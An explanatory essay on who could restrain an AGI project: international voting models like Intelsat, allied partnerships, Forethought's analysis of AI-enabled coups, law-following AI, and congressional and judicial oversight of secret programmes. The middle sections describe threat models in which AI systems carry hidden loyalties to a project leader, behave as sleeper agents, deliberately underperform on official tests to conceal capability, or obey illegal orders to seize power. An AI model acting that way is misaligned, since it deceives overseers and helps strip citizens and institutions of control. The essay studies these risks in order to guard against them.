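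This formula has an advantage over the two-thirds rule in the AGI draft because the United States needed someone else's votes, however large its own share became.

In practice, Intelsat's governing committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Under the 1964 agreement, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 1966), members had to "endeavour to act unanimously" and vote only if they failed. The Americans may have compromised to win consent, and smaller members may also have seen no point in opposing a decision they expected to lose.

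Voting also mattered less because a private American company, Comsat, ran the system. Congress had created Comsat for the purpose, and it managed the satellites and awarded the contracts. UK Parliament's *Communications satellites* records a complaint in the House of Commons in July 1969 that most of the contracts had gone to the United States and that Comsat was virtually an American organisation. The speaker acknowledged that Comsat had recently made great efforts to place work in Europe, even when European bids were not fully competitive. Abbott Washburn, a former American official, told COMSAT History that Intelsat in its first six years was "very much a creature of the United States".

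That changed when the members renegotiated. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, and Intelsat took over management from Comsat by 1979. The United States had promised new terms in exchange for early control, and it kept the promise even though it expected to lose influence. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

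An AGI project might not follow the same course as Intelsat. Everyone at the first Intelsat negotiations expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading away influence it expected to lose anyway. Forethought recognises that the United States might be less willing to do this if its lead in AI were growing. The United States also needed other countries to allocate radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory, while an AGI project might need its partners less over time. Intelsat still worked when armed forces built their own classified satellite systems outside it, but a secret military AI outside a joint AGI project would defeat much of the project's purpose.

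### A partnership without votes

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies that would be easier for Washington to accept. He compared it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States has first access to the aircraft. The AI computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security. The US government would probably notify and consult its allies but make the final decisions itself.

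Belfield thinks allies would still have some influence, because they could object to a decision and withdraw if that failed. The people running the project would also have to explain it to more people than if it were a secret national one, and it might be debated publicly in several countries. He ranks the allied project as less prone to misuse than a national or a private one, and the national project as the most prone. These rankings are his own judgements. He also ranks the allied project last for feasibility and behind the national one for security.

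In Bovens's terms, the allies Belfield describes would have information and could express a judgement, but their only sanction would be to withdraw. Threatening to withdraw might work while the project still needed their money, chips and researchers, but the threat would be weak once the data centres were complete and the AI could do the research. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, had no part in its decisions, and did not get access to the bomb after the war.

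MacAskill's design would give partners more power than this, because they could refuse consent to major decisions and perhaps switch off the computers. Both plans leave a role for domestic institutions alongside foreign partners. Belfield recommends strong protection for whistleblowers and robust oversight by Congress and the courts to counter the effects of secrecy. Under MacAskill's voting rules, the United States could make many decisions alone, and domestic institutions would be the main restraint on them.

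## The case that AGI would defeat both kinds of check

A court ruling or a vote on an international board has no effect until people carry it out. Ministry staff have to end the operation that a judge orders stopped, and engineers have to switch off the model that the members of a joint project vote to shut down. Some writers think AGI would undermine both kinds of check because a leader with enough AI workers would no longer need people who might side with the judge or the board.

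### The power to refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators need soldiers to provide force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse an order. Mature democracies rarely experience military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

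One of their examples of refusal is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The third official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. But Congress and the public learned from the refusals that Nixon's own officials thought the order was wrong, and Nixon resigned the following August. If obedient AI systems had held those posts, nobody would have resigned in protest.

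Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. This is a more demanding standard than AGI. An AGI that worked only through computers might replace intelligence analysts and tax officials but not infantry, who could still refuse orders. But a plotter would not have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

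### How a leader could do without people

The simplest method is to make AI workers openly loyal to whoever is in charge. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys military robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. The robots might then follow an illegal order. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because the developers are in a hurry and the commander-in-chief has legitimate authority over the armed forces.

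AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI project might direct AI researchers to give the next generation of systems a hidden loyalty to him. Those systems would pass it on to their successors, and the armed forces might eventually buy equipment that contained it. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them. As of April 2025, Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to detect, but expected it to become much harder to detect as AI improved.

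A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to hack into the army's drones, or to design new weapons without engineers who might alert the press. They might tell the AI to do badly on official tests so that outsiders wouldn't know what it could do.

Forethought combines all of these methods in a fictional American national project, "Project Prometheus". Its director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them build a secret loyalty into everything the project supplies to the armed forces. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. The president is the victim here, so restraining a national project means restraining the officials who run it as well as the president.

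Power could also shift without a coup. AI workers would let an elected leader watch more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents, which governments often lack the staff to do. AI systems loyal to the leader might replace officials in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. If taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages, the government might also depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do. Courts and elections would remain, but they would be less and less able to stop the leader.

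The same problem would affect an international project. Delegates could vote against the host government, but if AI systems guarded and operated the data centres, the host might ignore the vote. Unlike judges and legislators, partner countries have their own armies and territory. How much protection these would provide depends on how far ahead the project's AI is.

### Dominance abroad and at home

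In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider the case where no army could resist a state with superintelligence. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, as supporters of an American race against China often assume. They say this would require military capability to improve very suddenly and the new system to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents.

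They argue that whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country that built it, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

The case that AGI would defeat both kinds of check needs more than military superiority. The United States has had an overwhelming military advantage over many countries without its generals taking over at home, and nuclear weapons are of little use for policing a city. The argument also assumes that very few people would control the system and that it could do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials. The first assumption depends on how the government sets up the project, which supporters of constitutional checks and of shared control hope to influence.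 The second is plausible for superintelligence with access to robots.

Katzke and Futerman think a race would make good arrangements unlikely. The winning system would be developed "quickly, in secret, and without public input", leaving no time for the political philosophy and institutional design needed to make the project accountable. The essayist Michael Dickens adds that the danger exists whichever state wins. This weakens Harris and Harris's argument that an American project would have more public oversight than a Chinese one, because that advantage matters only if the oversight lasts after the race is won. Katzke and Futerman would prefer a world dominated by the United States to one dominated by China or Russia, but only if the United States remained a liberal democracy.

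They propose an international agreement not to build superintelligence, verified by inspections. They model the choice between racing and holding back as a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is better whatever the other state does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0.

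The model treats each state as a single actor, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own warning about power at home. If superintelligence would let its controllers dominate their fellow citizens, those controllers might want to race even though the country as a whole would be worse off. A restraint agreement would then depend on domestic institutions being strong enough to stop them, at least until it was signed and inspections had begun.

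The argument is also weaker for AGI than for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the benefits of AGI might come from spreading it through the economy, in which case the first state to develop it would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage. Replacing officials with obedient AI could still weaken a constitution, but partner governments would have a better chance of defending themselves.

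### The argument against a single project

If neither courts nor partners could reliably restrain one dominant project, it might be better not to create one. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether merging Western AI development into one project would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power.

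Critics of a single AGI project argue that rival developers have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. Competing companies also sell their best products widely, which gives the rest of society powerful AI, and a single project would have less incentive to do this. A single project would probably also work more closely with the White House, because a president can give more attention to one project than to several. A government could write rules to imitate some of these benefits, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but it could later abandon those rules more easily than companies could stop competing.

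Merging American developers into a single project would have some advantages. They would no longer race one another, and spies might have fewer security systems to penetrate. Forethought thinks regulation could reduce the racing without a merger, and expects a merger to make China speed up its own work and try harder to steal the technology.

Other opponents of centralisation have different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try new technologies without asking the authorities first, so he would have grounds to oppose government control of AI even if a coup were impossible. David Sacks, the investor whom Trump picked in December 2024 to advise him on AI, has welcomed close competition between American companies and worries that governments will use AI for surveillance and censorship. Forethought,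 by contrast, wants extensive government oversight of private developers but objects to putting all the capability in one place.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more concerned with who owns the project than with how many projects there are. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. He says this could create a "dual veto", since both the company and the government would have significant power over the project. He also expects a company to be more open to public scrutiny than a programme run by the security services, and trusts long-established property law more than an institution invented for AGI.

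Bostrom argues that world share ownership would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. A national project scores about 0.96, even if every American has an equal stake, while he estimates that world share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the coefficient measures how widely the project is owned, not whether its owners could stop it from doing something dangerous.

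Shareholders might have little control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and he suggests that founders might hold some of the most powerful class. If founders held 0.1% of all shares, all in that class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have a narrow majority of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that voting power should ideally be widely distributed, but a company would have to write that into its rules.

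Other safeguards would keep the host government from seizing the company. Some data centres would be abroad, and foreign governments could hold keys that the American ones would need to keep running. Each government would periodically send a signed message, and the computers would stop if too few arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, six governments would have to withhold theirs to cause a shutdown. No single leader could therefore halt the project by mistake or out of spite, as one could with the individual kill switches in Forethought's design for a shared project.

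Several private AI companies would not necessarily be independent centres of power. Bostrom notes that the US government has a great deal of control over defence contractors without owning them. It is their main customer, puts staff in their plants and can require them to fill its orders first. It might direct several AI companies in the same way. The dual veto might also be weakest at the most dangerous time, since Bostrom accepts that very fast AI progress might require an unusually close relationship between a company and the government, perhaps even a formal partnership.

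The number of companies might also fall without any government decision. In 2025 Forethought expected the rising cost of training to leave fewer firms at the frontier, and thought the first firm to automate AI research might leave the others far behind. The case for several projects therefore depends on their staying roughly equal and on no government controlling them all.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

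AI systems that replace people could still refuse orders if, as Aschenbrenner suggested, developers can train them to do so. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, especially in government. They call agents without such limits "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed mostly by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

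Earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI can read laws and reason about them with some reliability, and could consult a lawyer in difficult cases. They also argue that punishing the people who give illegal orders would not be enough. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so having the AI refuse an illegal order may be more valuable than suing afterwards.

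AI could be better than people at refusing unlawful orders. Nixon needed only one official to obey, and he found one after two had refused. If the same law-following AI did all three jobs, it would presumably refuse each time. It would also have no career or pension to protect. But if it made a mistake or had a hidden flaw, every copy might obey.

This reply assumes that somebody other than the leader can test the AI and stop him from altering or replacing it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them state power. The law would also have to settle what happens if the president deploys a system that failed this check. The proposal is at an early stage. Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions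 among more than forty scholars without claiming that they agreed. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks in comparative law, including Spanish law, for precedents that would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons.

Another difficulty is that the law can be unclear or unjust. A president and a court might disagree about whether an order is legal, and the AI would have to side with one of them. Forethought considers three ways for it to decide:

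- The AI could follow what the people who wrote its rules intended. They would then have great power, because their intentions might not be apparent to anyone else.
- It could predict how an appointed committee or a court would rule. But if every AI deferred to the committee, the committee could stage a coup itself.
- It could interpret the text for itself, and might then accept a loophole that nobody had anticipated.

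Forethought does not settle on any of these, and recommends testing systems on as many unusual cases as possible. People can also refuse orders that are legal but wrong, while an AI designed only to follow the law would carry them out.

Law-following AI would probably protect a country's own citizens better than foreigners. An American system could obey the US constitution and still help the president coerce another country, if American law allowed it. An international project could train its AI to follow a treaty, but the members would have to agree on what the treaty required and who would interpret it.

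### Rules against personal loyalty

Forethought also proposes rules about who may command AI systems. Human officers could each control a small number of autonomous weapons, so that a general would still need their cooperation, or large groups of weapons could require several officials to approve an order before acting. A court might have a veto. A more speculative rule would forbid autonomous weapons from ever firing on the country's own citizens, leaving the human army to respond to any domestic uprising.

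Other rules are meant to prevent secret loyalties. The armed forces would buy from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, so that one compromised system could not control the whole force. Auditors would examine the finished AI, its training data and, ideally, the code. An international project could extend these rules to countries by training its AI to refuse secret instructions from any one member and letting auditors from every member check it.

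These rules assume that the auditors can understand what they are checking. If a single project has a long lead, the only AI capable of finding a sophisticated hidden loyalty might be the project's own, and it might share that loyalty. Foreign auditors would be more independent of the president than domestic ones, but they might not have better AI. The rules are therefore easier to enforce when another developer has systems of similar ability.

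A determined leader might also repeal them, but Forethought thinks they would still help, partly because many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity arose. A president who has to persuade several officials and replace a supplier before he can misuse the AI may never try.

Forethought recommends that any single project answer to legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied governments. This position is less pessimistic than the argument that AGI would defeat every check. Forethought thinks human oversight can work if governments establish it before AI systems are capable enough to help with a coup.

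### Whether private developers would be safer

Keeping AGI out of government hands would leave it with company executives, and Aschenbrenner objected that they might be harder to restrain than a president. A chief executive does not face an elected legislature or a constitutional court inside the company. Forethought lists the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, along with heads of state and military officials. It thinks project leaders are the most likely to build secret loyalties into the AI, because they control how it is made.

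MacAskill and Hadshar's view that governments face fewer checks than companies may be consistent with this, because a government can restrain a company only while it is stronger than the company. The law would no longer restrain a company that could defeat the armed forces or had secretly compromised them.

The worry about private developers therefore supports government oversight more clearly than government ownership. Forethought suggests contracts in which a company and the government could each veto especially dangerous projects or uses of AI. The government could not rewrite the company's terms alone, and the company could not use the government's power without the government's consent. The arrangement depends on the government honouring a contract it had the power to break, and on courts being able to enforce it.

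## Whether a legislature would know about a secret project

Forethought wants any single AGI project to answer to legislative committees, but a committee cannot question a project it has never heard of. The US Congress paid for the Manhattan Project without a public debate, and most members did not know what it was, even though it cost about $2 billion and had 120,000 people working at its sites in early 1945.

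### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research, told President Franklin Roosevelt that moving from studying an atomic bomb to making one would cost $400 million. Bush warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (Alex Wellerstein, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, 2011). He feared leaks and doubted that legislators would see an atomic bomb as anything but science fiction. He suggested asking Congress for $315 million that Roosevelt could spend at his own discretion.

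Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for the Manhattan Project on 28 December 1942, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He had already demanded "absolute secrecy" in a short note to Vannevar Bush. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reports that officials came to read this as an order to conceal even the existence of a secret project.

At first the War Department paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had voted for the Army's engineers. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, this worked while the budgets were modest. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next financial year, and its leaders decided they would have to tell somebody in Congress. Roosevelt ordered them to brief the leaders of both parties.

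On 18 February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders. Stimson outlined the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the bomb's likely power, and Marshall described how it might help win the war. The three congressmen promised their full support and agreed to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. In June four senators heard much the same. They were the two party leaders and the chairman and senior minority member of the subcommittee on military spending.

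Congress funded the Manhattan Project under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says the sum was $800 million and that nobody questioned it in the floor debates of either chamber. One senator learned of a secret meeting about the project from a telephone call an hour beforehand, and was instructed not to tell his staff where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas, later wrote that he had never heard of fission until the day of the meeting.

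These seven leaders had accurate information and could have refused the money, but they were poorly placed to judge what they heard. All of it came from the officials who wanted the money, and the leaders could not ask their staff or an independent physicist. By agreeing to disguise the appropriation, they also took the decision away from more than 500 other members.

### Members who asked questions

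Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, led a committee that investigated waste in war production. In 1943 it came across a plant near Pasco, Washington, that was going to make plutonium, and asked the managers to testify. Stimson telephoned Truman on 17 June and asked him to leave the plant alone, and he agreed. The War Department also refused to let the committee visit, as Under Secretary Robert Patterson (1945) recalled in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. Truman still learned something of the project's goal and told a constituent about it. Wellerstein thinks this disclosure may have justified Roosevelt's fear of leaks.

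Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was more persistent. He paid for his own trips to inspect military sites and became suspicious when the Army would not let him into Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee. In February 1945 the War Department was short of money again and asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other funds into "expediting production". In a closed session, Patterson said that the project was extremely secret, that the president had ordered it and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He refused to answer several questions, and the subcommittee showed no sign of opposing the request.

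Engel, who sat on a different subcommittee, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, met him and two colleagues on 24 February. Patterson assured them that well-qualified scientists and capable companies were doing the work, but said he did not know its nature himself. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

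Stimson and Congressman John Taber then persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor, in return for a visit to part of the project. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Engel, Taber and three other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge in May 1945 and came back convinced that the money had been well spent. No senators visited a site until after Japan's surrender. Engel's seat on the committee had not been enough to get him a visit, and his threat to speak in public got him one only two months before the first bomb test.

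Secrecy also left Truman unprepared when he became president on Roosevelt's death in April 1945. He had his first full briefing on 25 April, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves's 23-page report, *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945), described the whole programme, including its funding and the plans for using the weapon. Stimson brought a shorter paper about the bomb's consequences for civilisation. The meeting lasted at most 45 minutes, and Truman complained that he did not like reading papers. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have taken in so much in that time.

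### What Britain knew, and what its Parliament did not

The British government knew more about the American bomb than most of Congress did. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use an atomic bomb without the other's consent. This gave Britain a formal veto over a weapon that most American legislators did not know was being developed. Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

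This is some evidence for shared control, since a project with partners cannot be secret from all of them. But the partners may not be told everything, and they may not tell their legislatures what they know. The National Counterintelligence Center notes that the Americans used their rules on compartmentalizing information as a convenient excuse for withholding it from the British.

In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain. Members of Congress did not know that they were breaking a wartime promise. The cut-off was one of Britain's reasons for building its own bomb, which it did in similar secrecy. In January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers made the decision in a cabinet committee. Attlee left out Hugh Dalton, the finance minister, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, who had both objected to the cost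 of atomic plants a few months earlier.

Parliament learned in May 1948 that Britain was developing atomic weapons, when the defence minister mentioned it in answer to a question. He declined to say more. The government hid the cost in the public accounts, and when Churchill returned to office in 1951 he discovered that it had spent nearly £100 million on the project.

This kind of secrecy is possible in peacetime. Britain was at peace when Attlee's committee met, and in the 1970s governments of both main parties spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to the country's nuclear missiles, without telling Parliament until 1980. British ministers normally control a majority in the House of Commons, so it is harder for a suspicious legislator to hold up funding there than in Washington.

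### What American law now requires

The Manhattan Project became the model for later secret programmes, with disguised budgets and minimal notice to Congress (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, 2014). Congress responded by giving itself legal rights to information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed".

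The committee had its own staff and could draft legislation. It also used its access, for example to investigate the Commission's management in the summer of 1949 after accusations by Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, an episode covered in Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the Commission. But some of the committee's most influential members wanted more bombs and pressed for the hydrogen bomb. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after critics complained that it had become too close to the nuclear industry. A well-informed committee may therefore do little to restrain a project that its members want to succeed.

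The Senate and House set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigators exposed assassination plots and domestic spying by the intelligence agencies. The law now requires the president to keep these committees informed. The rules are looser for covert action, meaning operations that influence events abroad while concealing the American role. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

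The US armed forces have special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than an ordinary secret classification. The Secretary of Defense can waive the normal reports to Congress on such a programme and inform only a few senior members.

| Activity | Whom the executive must tell | How it can tell fewer people |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence work in general | Both intelligence committees | It may withhold details to protect sources and methods |
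| Covert action | Both intelligence committees, normally in advance | Notice to eight leaders only |
| Military special access programme | The armed services and appropriations committees, 30 days before a new programme begins | After a waiver, only the chair and senior minority member of each committee |
| Civilian research | No special notice; ordinary budget requests and hearings | Classification of parts of the work |

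The reporting route for an AGI project would depend on which department ran it. Building AGI at home would not be covert action, so the president could not lawfully use the eight-leader rule merely to hide its development. If the Department of Defense ran the project as a special access programme, a waiver could restrict reporting almost as much as that rule does. A similar law covers special access programmes in the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. If private companies built the system with their own money and gave officials early access, there might be no government programme to report.

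These laws improve on the situation in 1944, when legislators had no right to be told anything. Since 2010 a president who uses the eight-leader rule has had to give written reasons, tell the other members of the intelligence committees that a restricted notice exists, and reconsider the restriction after 180 days. But the law imposes no automatic penalty for failing to notify Congress. Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran in January 1986 and ordered officials not to tell Congress, which found out in November after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

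### What a briefed member can do

The warrantless surveillance that followed the September 2001 attacks is a good test of how much it helps to notify legislators of a secret project. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some communications between the United States and other countries without the court warrants that a 1978 law required. His officials briefed a few congressional leaders, mostly the senior members of the intelligence committees.

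Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing in July 2003 and handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope. The surveillance continued, and he released the letter only after the *New York Times* had revealed the programme in December 2005.

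Rockefeller could question the officials, object in private and put his objection on record, but he could not hold a public hearing or explain to other senators why they should vote to cut the programme's funding. The Constitution would have protected him from prosecution for revealing the programme on the Senate floor, but the Senate could have punished him, and the disclosure might have helped terrorists evade surveillance. By keeping quiet, he also gave the administration grounds to say that Congress knew about the programme.

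A member may also misunderstand a briefing. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2001, later said he had left one believing the change was in technology, not in policy. Cheney disputed such accounts, and because no staff were present, it was hard to establish who was right. The risk would be greater with AGI, because officials could describe a change in whose orders an AI obeys as a technical update.

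Briefing a few leaders about the surveillance had not led Congress to debate it. Once the surveillance was public, Congress held hearings and changed the law. It legalised much of the programme in 2007 and 2008, but also gave a court a larger role.

### What an AGI project could still hide

A government would find it difficult to hide the existence of a large AGI project today. The project would need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and chips from commercial manufacturers, all of which leave traces in satellite images, planning applications and company accounts. Officials may not want to hide it either. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has publicly called for a "Manhattan Project 2" in AI, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*.

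But the wartime sites were visible too. Engel knew that Oak Ridge existed, and Patterson warned Stimson that members were hearing about the project from constituents and growing impatient because they could learn nothing official about it. Nearly all of them were unaware of its purpose. A legislator today would easily guess the purpose of a guarded data centre full of AI chips, but she would not know how capable the best model inside was, who could give it instructions, or what they were asking it to do. The same building can be used to train a commercial chatbot one month and a cyberweapon the next, and it may look the same from outside.

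Two of the pressures that forced disclosure in the 1940s could also be weaker for an AGI project. The Manhattan Project outgrew the money that officials could divert, which is why they went to Rayburn. A project that relied on companies' existing data centres, or on the no-year funding that Harris and Harris recommend, might go much longer without a new vote. The bomb needed tens of thousands of workers, whose talk reached their representatives. An AGI project that used AI to do its research might need only a few hundred people, most of them living under strict security.

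Edmondson asked people in Congress whether such a secret could be kept there now, and many thought somebody would rush to tell the press. She told Statecraft that she was less sure, because senior members of the defence and intelligence committees usually keep secrets and some intelligence spending still does not appear openly in the budget. Someone inside the project might well leak it instead, but a legislature that relies on leaks cannot choose when it learns of a problem.

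### The "double black box"

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, has studied how Congress might oversee AI that is already classified. Her Just Security article *The Double Black Box*, which previews her 2025 book of the same name, describes national security decisions as one black box, because classification hides them from the public and makes them hard for Congress to check. AI is a second, because even its users often cannot tell why it made a recommendation. So an official may be unable to explain a decision to Congress even if he wants to.

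Secrecy also divides knowledge within the government. A Justice Department lawyer may have clearance for a case about nuclear secrets but not for a counter-terrorism operation, as Deeks told Lawfare. Patterson similarly asked for money for a project whose nature he said he did not know. A committee questioning officials about an AGI project would have to find out which of them knew about the whole project.

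Congress might not know what to ask about. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Faiza Patel's (2025) review of Deeks's book, summarises several of Deeks's examples. Legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much it did without human direction, or whether intelligence officers used AI to write an important report. They may therefore miss the incidents that most need investigating. In a lecture reported by Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks described existing oversight by Congress and the courts as imperfect and reactive.

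Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled partly on the covert action rules. It would restrict some uses, require regular reports and notice of certain decisions, and ban AI from nuclear command and control. She also proposes a Joint Committee on AI with a permanent staff, which would give members some of the technical advice that Rockefeller lacked. The committee might come to promote the technology it oversaw, as the old atomic committee did. Deeks worries that Congress has little interest in oversight because both parties want to beat China.

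Faiza Patel, who co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, supports better reporting but doubts that the covert action model fits. A covert operation is a separate event that a president approves, while a military AI may run all day and produce thousands of recommendations. Congress would have to decide which recommendations to hear about, and might need simulations or case studies to understand them.

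For an AGI project, Congress could avoid part of this difficulty by requiring notice of a few decisions that people still make, such as starting a training run above a certain size, letting AI carry out most of the research, giving a new agency access, or changing whose instructions the system follows. A fixed list would miss dangers that nobody had predicted, and the project could delay a report by disputing whether it had crossed a threshold. But the list would still be harder to evade than a general duty to keep Congress informed, because each item leaves records that a cleared inspector could check.

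Deeks also suggests that foreign allies could restrain secret American uses of AI, since they may see some of the tools and the United States often needs their help. She acknowledges that they have often promised not to reveal what they know. Britain had made a similar promise about the atomic bomb, and it consented to the bomb's use in July 1945, when most members of Congress still did not know it existed.

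## Whether courts would examine a classified project

People whom the government has harmed can sue, so courts can learn about a project without waiting for Congress. Suppose an accountant has publicly criticised the government. Within a single month, an airline turns her away from two flights, the tax authorities audit her, and a federal agency cancels her contract. She believes that a classified AI system has marked her as a threat. To win, she would have to prove that the system affected her, obtain evidence of what it did, and persuade a judge to overrule officials on a matter of national security.

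### Proving that the system affected her

American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has "standing", meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged the 2008 law that had legalised much of the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance. They often spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to watch, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they had no standing. Their injury had to be "certainly impending", and they could only guess that the government would target their contacts, use this particular law and intercept their own conversations. The cost of the flights did not count as an injury, because they had chosen to pay it out of fear of surveillance they could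 not prove was coming.

Four months later, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked a secret order that made the telephone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now show that the government had collected its records, and it sued. In 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that the collection was illegal.

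A system that only rates citizens might not injure anyone in the legal sense. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that the false label had concretely injured only the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses. On that reasoning, a citizen could not sue over a secret threat score until somebody used it against her.

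The accountant's missed flights would help her case because they are a visible injury. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, learned in 2010 that he was on the government's no-fly list and sued in 2013. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued that this ended the case. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let his suit continue because the government had not shown that it would keep him off the list. But Fikre knew which list he was challenging, while the accountant would have to connect her misfortunes to a system that the government might refuse to confirm or deny.

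### Obtaining the evidence

If the accountant did establish standing, she would ask for the system's records. The government could then claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force would not let even the trial judge read it, so he ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court, which had not read the report either, reversed his decision by six votes to three.

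The Court said that the head of the department concerned must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The judge should examine the claim more closely when the plaintiff has a greater need for the evidence. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, even the greatest need cannot overcome the privilege. The Court also warned judges not to insist automatically on seeing the evidence, even in private.

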